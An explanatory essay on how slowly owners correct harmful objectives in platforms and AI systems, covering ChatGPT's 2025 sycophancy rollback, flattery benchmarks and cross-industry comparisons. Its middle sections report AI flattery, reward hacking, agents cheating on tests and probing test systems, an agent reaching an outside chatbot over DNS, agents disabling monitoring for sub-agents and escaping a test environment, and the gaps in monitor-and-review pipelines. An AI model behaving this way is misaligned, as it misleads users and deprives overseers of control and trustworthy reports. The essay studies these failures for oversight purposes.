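In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users, and withdrew the update within five days. It could do this quickly because it had kept the earlier version. Changing what a chatbot has learned to do is slower, because the company has to train a new version. Researchers had described flattery as a general fault of AI chatbots by 2023, and tests in autumn 2026 still found it.

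### How a reward becomes a habit

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text using billions of stored numbers called parameters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company adjusts the parameters in an update. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good responses written by people or other models. Then, in a stage called reinforcement learning, it has the model write its own responses, scores them, and changes the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

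The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight. OpenAI has not published the formula, but a simple version would look much like the one that ranks a feed:

reward = main score + (w × user-feedback score)

Suppose someone shows the model a weak business plan, and it tries two responses. The scores are invented.

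| Response | Main score | User-feedback score | Reward if w is 0.2 | Reward if w is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the plan's main flaw | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| Calls the plan brilliant | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.40 |

When *w* is above 0.6, the flattering response earns more, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

Facebook's software calculates scores each time it fills a feed, so a new weight can change the next screen a user sees. A chatbot's reward is calculated during training, not while the chatbot talks to a user, and training builds the reward's effects into the model's parameters. Changing the reward later does not change those parameters, so to correct the chatbot's objective, the company also has to train a model with the new reward and release it. The release is the correction date, because users get the old behaviour until then.

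OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, in about a year. If a model trained with a repaired reward had to wait for the next regular update, it would take two or three months to reach users. A rollback needs no training because the company only has to load the old parameters. OpenAI's rollback took about a day.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI wanted the update to make ChatGPT's personality feel more intuitive, according to its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

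One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). It called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much of the shift came from the buttons. The new model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users reported that it supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

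OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before the launch. Its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of the automated tests it used to approve releases measured it, and the automated test results generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the users' approval and decided to launch.

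The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same feedback that the update had added to the reward, so a model that had learned to flatter people into clicking thumbs-up would do well in the test. Facebook had a similar problem when it used the same points to rank its feed and to judge whether the new ranking worked.

The test also measured how much people used the model, and flattery may have increased that too. In experiments by Cheng and co-authors (*Science*, 2026), participants discussed real conflicts in their lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using it.

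OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It spent the next two days monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It began rolling back the update on Monday.

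The new system prompt was a constraint, because it instructed the model to behave differently without changing what training had rewarded. The rollback removed the parameters shaped by the new reward, which corrected the part of the problem that the update had introduced. Users' complaints, some from well-known figures in the industry, probably prompted OpenAI to act. OpenAI says it also watched internal signals, but its internal measures had looked good when it launched the model.

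OpenAI then promised to change its launch rules. Problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release even when A/B tests look good, and the company planned to add sycophancy tests to its approval process. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

These rules govern which models OpenAI releases. They do not change what it rewards in training, although a team whose models keep failing a sycophancy test has a good reason to change the reward. OpenAI's first statement did promise to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight in the reward, similar to YouTube's addition of survey answers to watch time. Neither of OpenAI's statements gives the new weights or a date for the revision, so nobody outside the company can tell when it happened.

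### Two ways to date the same fault

The April update has one of the shortest delays in any documented case. The result is very different for flattery as a general fault.

| | The April 2025 update | Flattery in AI chatbots generally |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 24 April 2025 | 2023 at the latest |
| Knowledge | 27 April 2025 | Between 2023 and April 2025 |
| Exposure | Within days of the release, as users complained | 2023, in research papers |
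| First response | 27 April 2025 (new system prompt) | Unclear |
| Correction | 29 April 2025 (rollback complete) | None by September 2026 |
| Correction delay | About two days | At least 17 to 37 months |

Sunday 27 April is the safer date for when OpenAI knew of the update's sycophancy. Its testers sensed before the launch that something was off, which might justify an earlier date, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and a vague impression is weak evidence of a specific fault. Counting from the testers' remarks would probably add days or weeks to the delay.

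The earliest reasonable starting point for sycophancy in general is August 2023. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a paper from that month by Jerry Wei and colleagues, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, which described the fault and tested a way to reduce it 20 months before OpenAI's update. The paper does not prove that OpenAI had evidence about its own models, but the company has said that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the launch, so it knew of the risk by April 2025 at the latest.

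The end date is harder to determine. Outsiders can measure how often a model flatters people, but they cannot see the reward it was trained on. A company might have corrected the reward and still have a model that flatters, because the model also learned from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery. The case is open in the sense that no developer has shown that it removed the incentive, and the behaviour has not gone away.

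### How much flattery remains

Some kinds of flattery have almost disappeared. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they estimated how much of the original effect remained:

relative effect = effect in the newest models ÷ effect in the original paper

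A finding counted as expired if its result was 0.2 or less. By 30 September 2026, 22 of the 50 findings had expired and another 17 had weakened. Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had expired. Newer models rarely abandon a correct answer just because a user challenges it. But three findings had grown stronger, including one that models give more praise to whatever the user seems to prefer.

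This may reflect what developers can easily test. They can count how often a chatbot changes a right answer to a wrong one, because they can check the answers. Excess praise is harder to detect and penalise, because how much praise a poem deserves, for example, is a matter of judgement.

A month after OpenAI's rollback, researchers had found sycophancy across the models they tested, according to VentureBeat's *After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement*. Cheng and co-authors later found that AI models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than human respondents did. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o, but that even updated models showed substantial levels of such behaviour. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on a sycophancy test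 (lower is better), according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan.

A single-question test may also miss flattery that develops over a long conversation. *SPINE* (2026) measures sycophancy under pressure over many turns. OpenAI had said memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that used two weeks of people's real conversations with a model. Adding this history made four of the five models tested more agreeable.

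Outside audits go out of date quickly, too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that the same model service gave opposite results in tests two months apart, presumably because the company behind it had changed the model in between. An auditor who tested only once could have recorded a correction that did not last, or missed one that came a few weeks later.

Sycophancy is hard to correct partly because a model should sometimes change its answer when a user objects. If it says that 17 times 6 is 112 and the user replies that it is 102, the model should accept the correction. A reward that penalises every change of answer would make the model stubborn, a risk that *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes. The paper also cites a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.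 Developers who train a chatbot to be friendly therefore have to check whether the training has also made it sycophantic.

Users can also press a company to bring back a more sycophantic model. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, which was less sycophantic. Many users objected, and within days the company made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. Users had various reasons for preferring it, and many may have missed its warmth or writing style more than its compliments. But the decision kept the more sycophantic model in use among people who had grown attached to it.

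Facebook saw no fall in activity when it stopped rewarding angry reactions, and few people probably noticed the change. Users are much more likely to notice when a company replaces a chatbot's model, because they are used to the way it talks. They can speed up a correction, as they did when their complaints made OpenAI roll back the April update, but they can also slow one down if they like the behaviour the company wants to remove.

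### Coding models that pass tests without doing the task

Developers often train models to write code by rewarding them when the code passes a set of tests, which serve as a proxy for whether the program works. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the tests use three particular lists. The model can write a general sorting method or store the three correct answers. Both programs pass, so they get the same reward if it depends only on passing the tests.

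Anthropic disclosed an example of what researchers call reward hacking when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The model sometimes wrote code that returned the values a test expected instead of solving the general problem.

The same habit can appear in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by running programs or using websites. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find hidden text while staying within set limits. Every model it tested for this behaviour tried to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, with 475 runs per model. The OpenAI models differ by about a dozen runs at most, which could be chance,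 so the rates show no clear improvement from one model to the next.

Asking models about cheating is also an unreliable way to discover it. When AISI asked the models about their actions, they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. A developer that relied on a model's own account would therefore learn of the problem late, if at all.

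Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment at the security company Dreadnode with 22 models and 23 tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when told not to, and much of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test.

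Like OpenAI's emergency system prompt, these instructions constrain a model's behavior. The models had already learned in training to seek a pass, and the instructions only made some ways of getting one less attractive. Changing the training appears to matter more. AISI concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains its model, not just on how capable it is, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

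Gray Swan's results from December 2026 support this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 settings and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

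| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors"). All the models in the table are recent, so age differences cannot explain much of the range in cheating rates. Some developers have almost eliminated cheating on these tasks, while others sell agents that cheat more than half the time.

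Some of the difference between OpenAI's 0.8% and the 12.6% that AISI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the tests, because AISI used cybersecurity exercises and Gray Swan used ordinary work tasks. The two figures therefore don't establish that OpenAI fixed most of the problem within months. Google's models took the same test, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, Flash is Google's label for its faster and cheaper models, which may be more prone to cheating for other reasons.

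Anthropic knew about the fault no later than February 2025. Fable 5.2 came out 21 months later and still cheated in 4.1% of runs, though the company may have corrected most of the fault much earlier. Running a single test on every Claude model released since February 2025 would show when the behaviour changed, but not when Anthropic changed the reward.

A delay in correcting cheating may matter more than a delay in correcting flattery. InternetUA reports an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

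### How long it takes to stop an agent

When an agent starts doing something harmful, its developer can stop it long before anyone retrains the model. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose a way to measure how long this takes. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and are concerned about AI companies handing over more of their own research to agents. Other AI systems monitor most of these agents and raise a flag when something looks wrong. The proposed measure adds three lags:

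time to review and patch = action to flag + flag to review + review to remedy

In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that an agent had used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

| Lag | Time | Share of the total |
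|---|---|---|
| Action to flag | At most 15 minutes | 9% |
| Flag to review | 3 minutes | 2% |
| Review to remedy | 150 minutes | 89% |

The total is at most 2 hours and 48 minutes. Nearly all the delay came after a person had started looking at the problem, so a faster monitor would have saved only a few minutes. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public documents that OpenAI's reviewers should dismiss a flag or pause the agent within 30 minutes, but acknowledge that some cases take much longer. An agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. Some monitors can block an action immediately, but the agent can then look for another way to do the same thing.

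A serious incident could also produce more flags than people can review. Anthropic's monitors raise about 100,000 flags a week, which automated filters reduce to about 50 that a person reads. If one incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, clearing them at that pace would take 100 weeks. The company would surely assign more reviewers to clear them faster. Still, review might take much longer to begin during a large incident than the 18 minutes it took at OpenAI.

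The measure also leaves out anything the monitors miss, because the count starts only when something is flagged. OpenAI's agents, for example, have launched other agents with monitoring turned off. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose a separate test, in which a company plants faults in its agents' work and counts how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

Measured by the five dates, the time to review and patch ends with the first response. Stopping a run does not correct the objective, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Every other agent that uses the same model has the same tendencies, and Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August 2026. If training rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any available route, the next agent that gets stuck may also look for a forbidden route.

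Blocking the route that the agent used would be a constraint that stops other agents from contacting a chatbot that way, but not from finding another connection. To correct the objective, OpenAI would have to work out which reward had encouraged the behaviour, change it, and replace the model with one trained on the new reward. The first response to the incident came within three hours, but Pistillo and colleagues give no date for such a change, so there is no known correction.

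Anthropic has reported that it almost always reviews flagged activity within a week. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the company should also report how quickly it resolves the problems it finds. Outsiders could then see whether the company had removed a fault from later models or the fault had only stopped when one run ended.

They also warn that an uncorrected fault could affect later models. Unlike Facebook's ranking formula, AI models increasingly help to write their replacements. Agents already write most of the code at Anthropic, and AI systems supply some of the rewards used in training. A flawed agent could therefore help to train a successor with the same flaw, or interfere with the tests meant to find it. This is mostly a prediction, and people still approve the most important decisions at these companies.

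## Why some corrections take days and others years

In the twelve cases below, correction took between two days and more than five years. Where a date was disputed, the table uses the safest one.

| Case | Onset | Knowledge | Exposure | First response | Correction | Delay | Trigger | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | 24 Apr 2025 | 27 Apr 2025 | Apr 2025 | 27 Apr 2025 | 29 Apr 2025 | 2 days | User complaints | Changed, by rollback |
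| YouTube's ranking by clicks | By 2011 | Sept 2011 | Mar 2012 | Mar 2012 | Mar 2012 | 6 months | Internal evidence | Changed |
| Facebook's angry reaction | Feb 2017 | Nov 2019 | Sept 2021 | Apr 2019 | Oct 2020 | 11 months | Internal evidence | Changed |
| New York's driver pay formula | May 2024 | June 2024 | June 2024 | July 2024 | Aug 2025 | 13 months | Press reports and a failed voluntary deal | Changed |
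| Facebook's political posts | Jan 2018 | Apr 2019 | Sept 2021 | Spring 2020 | July 2022 | 39 months | User surveys, and criticism after the Capitol riot | Changed |
| Uber's driver matching | By 2016 | July 2018 | By 2018 | 2018 | By end of 2022 | At most 53 months | Internal evidence | Changed |
| Meituan's delivery deadlines | By 2019 | Sept 2020 | Sept 2020 | Sept 2020 | End of 2025 | 64 months | Press, then state and union pressure | Partly changed |
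| YouTube's borderline videos | By 2017 | Nov 2017 | By Oct 2017 | Jan 2019 | None known | At least 14 months | Press and advertisers | Limited |
| Uber's emergency surge prices | Oct 2012 | Oct 2012 | Oct 2012 | July 2014 | None | At least 20 months | State attorney general | Limited |
| Meta's feeds for teenagers | Unknown | June 2023 | Sept 2021 | By Aug 2026 | None | At least 32 months | Lawsuits | Limited |
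| Flattery by chatbots in general | By 2023 | Aug 2023 to Apr 2025 | 2023 | Unclear | None | At least 17 months | None yet | Open |
| Amazon's warehouse quotas | By 2019 | Aug 2020 | Nov 2019 | Spring 2021 | None | At least 49 months | None yet | Open |

"Limited" marks cases with a constraint but no known correction, so those delays are minimums too. YouTube's survey scores and AI agents that cheat on tests are left out because the start or end of each delay has no reliable date.

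Five explanations for the differences seem plausible, and each makes a prediction that these cases could contradict.

### Cost to the company's main goal

If potential losses explain the delays, corrections that lose a company little should come quickly, and those that lose it a lot should come slowly or never. Correcting a feed can reduce how much people use it. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, some of whom received randomly chosen posts instead of personalised ones. Those users saw 27% less toxic content, but their overall use fell by 35%. That overstates the loss from a targeted correction, because a random feed also discards everything useful about the ranking. A narrower experiment on Facebook removed only reshared posts. People saw much less from untrustworthy sources but also clicked and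 reacted less, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

Managers do consider lost usage when they decide how to correct a platform. An internal memo on Facebook's "bad for the world" test, quoted by SFist (2020), called the results good except for a fall in visits, which had "motivated us to try a different approach".

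Facebook's handling of the angry reaction contradicts the prediction. Setting the reaction's weight to zero had no effect on activity, yet the company waited until 11 months after its own study and more than three years after it began rewarding the reaction. Managers could not be sure of the result in advance, so they might have delayed because they feared that engagement would fall. But the staff member Merrill and Oremus quote on why the 2019 proposal failed mentioned reluctance to distinguish between emotions, not a risk to engagement.

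YouTube's switch to watch time contradicts the prediction that corrections take longer when a company has more to lose. The switch took only six months, even though the site lost a fifth of its views. Potential losses explain particular refusals, such as those by Zuckerberg and Amazon's managers in 2020, better than they explain how long corrections take in general.

### Whether the people harmed can leave

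A company that fears losing people is likely to correct harms to its customers sooner than harms to its workers, who usually find it harder to leave. Facebook was concerned about losing users in 2018. Hagey and Horwitz quote an employee who said in an internal training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

The prediction fits the extreme cases well. ChatGPT's users waited two days for a correction and YouTube's viewers about six months, while Meituan's riders waited more than five years and Amazon's pickers are still waiting. The prediction fits teenagers on Instagram poorly. They can delete the app whenever they like, but part of the alleged harm is that they find it hard to stop using it, so the fault itself may keep them there. Uber's passengers could also switch to a rival, but they could not see how risky a match was, and Uber took up to 53 months to use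 its risk scores nationwide.

People may leave because of the correction. In Kalra's experiment, use fell mainly among people who had been most interested in toxic posts, and the most affected users moved to other apps. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem when users demanded that it bring back GPT-4o.

### Whether outsiders can see the harm

Some harms are easy for anyone to demonstrate. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how Twitter users discovered that the site's automatic picture cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter had tested the software for bias before release, but users found the problem by posting test images, comparing results and building on each other's findings. Anyone can also test ChatGPT for flattery by showing it a bad business plan. But nobody outside Amazon could have calculated how much compression builds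 up in a picker's back over a shift.

In the table, making a harm visible seems to speed up the first response more than the correction. Meituan acted a day after *Renwu*'s report but took 64 months to end its fines. Amazon's injury records were public nine months before its own researchers reported on the causes, and the quotas are still in place. Facebook, by contrast, corrected the weight on anger before outsiders knew what the weight was.

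Research on audits also suggests that exposing a fault is often not enough to get it corrected. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic studies, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some led to results such as a redesign, a recall or a new rule.

### Whether the owner can go back

If a saved version is what made OpenAI's rollback so fast, other owners who could go back should also have been quick.

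Most of the companies could have returned to their earlier practice, but they were slow to do so. Facebook could have restored the angry reaction's original weight on any day after raising it. Amazon had already suspended write-ups for slow work when its researchers asked it to keep them suspended, but it brought them back.

An owner can also roll back an improvement. After the US election in November 2020, Facebook employees asked whether temporary changes that had produced a "nicer news feed" could stay, according to The New York Times' *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020). Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said there had never been a plan to make them permanent. Having a saved earlier version makes correction faster, but most of the delay in these cases came before anyone started correcting the system.

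### Pressure from competitors

An owner may wait because a rival would gain from the change. In that case, corrections should come faster once a rule applies to the whole industry. Meituan and its competitors ended their fines during a campaign that covered all of them, and New York's commission changed the rules for Uber and Lyft on the same day.

But chatbot developers also compete fiercely, and OpenAI took two days to correct its update. The difference may lie in what customers want. A food platform that relaxed its deadlines risked losing customers to a faster one, whereas OpenAI risked losing customers by keeping an update that many of them disliked. Competition would then delay corrections that make a service worse for customers and speed up those they ask for. Amazon fits this explanation, since its customers like fast delivery. The explanation does not cover Facebook's handling of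 the angry reaction emoji, because no rival appears in the documents about that decision.

These explanations overlap too much to separate with only twelve cases. The ChatGPT update was easy to see and easy to reverse, and it bothered people who could leave. Almost none of this is true of Amazon's quotas, so comparing the two cases cannot show which factor mattered.

The cases with a mixture of advantages suggest that corrections may also be faster when the people with the evidence have the authority to act. Goodrow ran YouTube's recommendations, and New York's commission controlled its formula. Facebook's and Amazon's researchers had to persuade senior managers. Since this idea comes from the cases in the table, only other cases can test it.

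### Forty abandoned or contested systems

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to make organisations stop using harmful algorithms, such as chatbots, facial recognition and software that allocated welfare benefits. The study drew cases from different fields, using incident databases, earlier research and conversations with experts, and included only those with enough public documents to build a timeline. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, mostly by their own decision.

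Whenever a court or government agency forced the abandonment of a system, the process took much longer, in some cases several years. Arkansas, for example, took three years to give up software that had cut disabled people's hours of home care. In a similar case in Idaho, the lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts.

The courts may not have caused the delay. Owners who give in early never reach a judgment, so the cases that do mostly involve stubborn owners. Johnson and colleagues also compared the timelines by reading them, without a statistical test. They did find that new laws banning a type of system took far less time than lawsuits under existing law.

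Some of their other findings support explanations that the twelve cases left uncertain. Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems used on people who might not know about them, which fits the idea that customers have more influence. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than software built into a bureaucracy. When courts struck down benefits algorithms, officials had to quickly find another way to assess people. Publicity could also bring quick changes. Oregon decided to drop a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after an Associated Press story, though the pilot had been running for four years.

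Abandoning a system is more drastic than correcting its objective, but it may not end the harm everywhere. After Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction software PredPol, the company that made it renamed itself and kept selling to other cities.

### A thousand incidents

In a larger study, *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined what happens after an AI system causes harm, using 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection based mainly on news reports.

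| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The party responsible made a public statement | 541 | 51% |
| A developer changed the system's design or its safeguards | 112 | 11% |
| Someone withdrew a product or feature for good | 47 | 4% |

Companies that make or sell AI initiated 109 of the 112 design changes. "Initiated" here means that they made the change, whatever prompted it, so the figure doesn't show that companies mostly correct themselves. Normally only a company can edit its own software, so Uber's price cap would probably count as the company's action even though an attorney general had demanded it.

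The shares are also approximate because a language model did most of the classification, and it agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample. Design changes are uncommon, so a modest number of errors could noticeably alter their total.

Neither study measures the time between an owner's first evidence of harm and the correction, because public sources rarely show when the owner knew. The studies also don't distinguish a new objective from a new limit on the old one. They would count both a chatbot company that adds a filter and one that retrains its model as having made a design change.

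### How long drugs stay on the market

Medicine has better records. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers products withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first published report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and the middle half of the products took between 1 and 15 years. For products launched after 1960, the median was three years.

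Reported deaths did not always lead to a drug's quick withdrawal. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015) covers 81 drugs that were launched after 1950 and later withdrawn because of deaths. Of these, 38% were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years.

The seven completed corrections in the table have a median delay of 13 months, which is shorter than the median for drugs, but the drug delays are counted from an earlier point. They begin with a first report, which may describe a single patient, and such case reports were the best evidence behind 71% of the withdrawals. The closest equivalent at Facebook is the employee's prediction of late 2017. Counted from then, the delay for the angry reaction would be about 34 months, close to the median for newer drugs.

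The end points also differ. Withdrawing a drug removes all its revenue and may leave patients without a treatment they need, whereas Facebook lost nothing measurable by changing one weight. Adding a warning to a drug's label would be a closer match to changing a weight, and regulators may do that long before a withdrawal. The drug delays are also counted only until the first country acted, and only 9% of the products were withdrawn worldwide. By that standard, Facebook's delay would have ended by April 2020, because it was already changing how it ranked reshares in Ethiopia and Myanmar when Zuckerberg declined to go further that month.

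The drug studies are most useful for testing whether faster detection leads to faster action. Doctors reported adverse reactions sooner for newer drugs, but the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten for products launched after 1960. This matches the cases in which the public learned of a harm quickly and the owner still took years to act.

Deadlines might speed up corrections. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports security flaws to software companies, gives them 120 days to release a fix. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in security research, the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Companies seem to use most of the time they are given but usually finish. However, security fixes rarely threaten a company's income, so companies would probably put up more resistance to a deadline for changing a profitable objective.

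### The cases that go uncounted

All these comparisons depend on which cases become known. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters a harm must pass to appear in a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit its definition.

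Differences in the chance of passing each filter compound. Suppose a shocking chatbot reply has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, and a slow harm such as worsening sleep has a 50% chance. The chatbot reply would reach the database 53% of the time (0.9⁶) and the slow harm less than 2% of the time (0.5⁶). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives emotional dependence as an example of a harm that rarely produces a single event to report. If slow harms also take longer to correct, the databases make owners appear to correct harms faster than they do.

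Public records can make corrections look slower than they are, because engineers fix many faults before the public hears of them, often after an automatic alert. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers resolved faults detected by monitoring software faster than those reported by people, partly because the alerts linked to instructions. Most of these faults are ordinary breakdowns, such as an expired security key, but a company could catch a badly chosen weight in an objective the same way.

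Companies also publish little about the faults that do become public. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, searched a database of 962 incidents and found only five official statements that a developer or operator had volunteered. None explained what the company would do differently. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* lists 399 changes that Facebook announced from 2016 to 2025, but outsiders learned about the angry reaction's weight from a leak. If Facebook's engineers often spotted and removed harmful weights within a week, the company's typical delay would be much shorter than the table suggests.

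How a case becomes known also affects what appears to have triggered the correction. Press coverage will seem to prompt a large share of corrections because journalists are involved in every case they uncover. Corrections that begin and end inside a company are the least likely to be counted.

The bias from leaving out open cases is easier to estimate. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include the five uncorrected cases. It counts each one for as long as there is evidence about it and then drops it from the calculation.

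Four of the twelve objectives had been corrected by 13 months, which left 8/12. The next correction, for Facebook's political posts, came at 39 months. By then, four of the open cases had passed the end of their evidence, so only four cases remained under observation, and one of those four was corrected:

share still uncorrected after 39 months = 8/12 × 3/4 = 1/2

Including the open cases triples the estimated median, from 13 months to 39. The method assumes that owners in the cases it drops later make corrections at the same rate as the others. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases, and it leaves out repairs and harms that nobody outside the companies has recorded.

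## Whether the platform record applies to AI systems

Only two of the twelve cases involve AI chatbots. The others bear on AI only if its developers are likely to behave as platforms and employers have. The argument that they will has four premises:

1. Owners often had evidence of harm long before they changed the objective.
2. Most of the delay came from the owners' position, and less of it from technical difficulty. Owners gained from the metric, other people bore the harm, and the owners held the evidence.
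3. AI developers are in the same position.
4. Delay costs more with AI, because AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and with less supervision.

If the premises are true and nobody outside the company makes developers act sooner, they will correct harmful AI objectives only after serious harm that an earlier, feasible correction would have prevented.

### Where the argument comes from

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Facebook's 2018 formula went through both stages in little more than a year. Staff chose the weights in about a month and could only guess at many of the effects. By 2019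 they had evidence of those effects, but the company was also using the formula's points to judge its teams.

The dilemma would trouble even an owner with nothing to gain, so it can explain delay without self-interest. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which early rules on AI may entrench bad policies and late ones may leave people exposed to serious risks. The paper presents California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, as a way to ease this dilemma. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, which the state can use to write better rules later.

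In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that software rewarded for clicks can get more of them by finding items a person already likes or by shifting the person's tastes until their clicks are easier to predict. He thought people with extreme political views were more predictable, so the software might push people towards extremes without anyone intending it. The YouTube audits give this idea little support, at least for 2021 and 2022. Reaction weights and delivery deadlines are better evidence that a simple objective can do harm nobody planned.

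Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained in *What failure looks like* (2019) why correction might become harder over time. Machine learning is good at improving what people can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, and worse at achieving what they want, such as less crime. Christiano expected people to cope for a while by improving the measures and adding restrictions. Eventually the systems would be too complicated for anyone to see what needed fixing.

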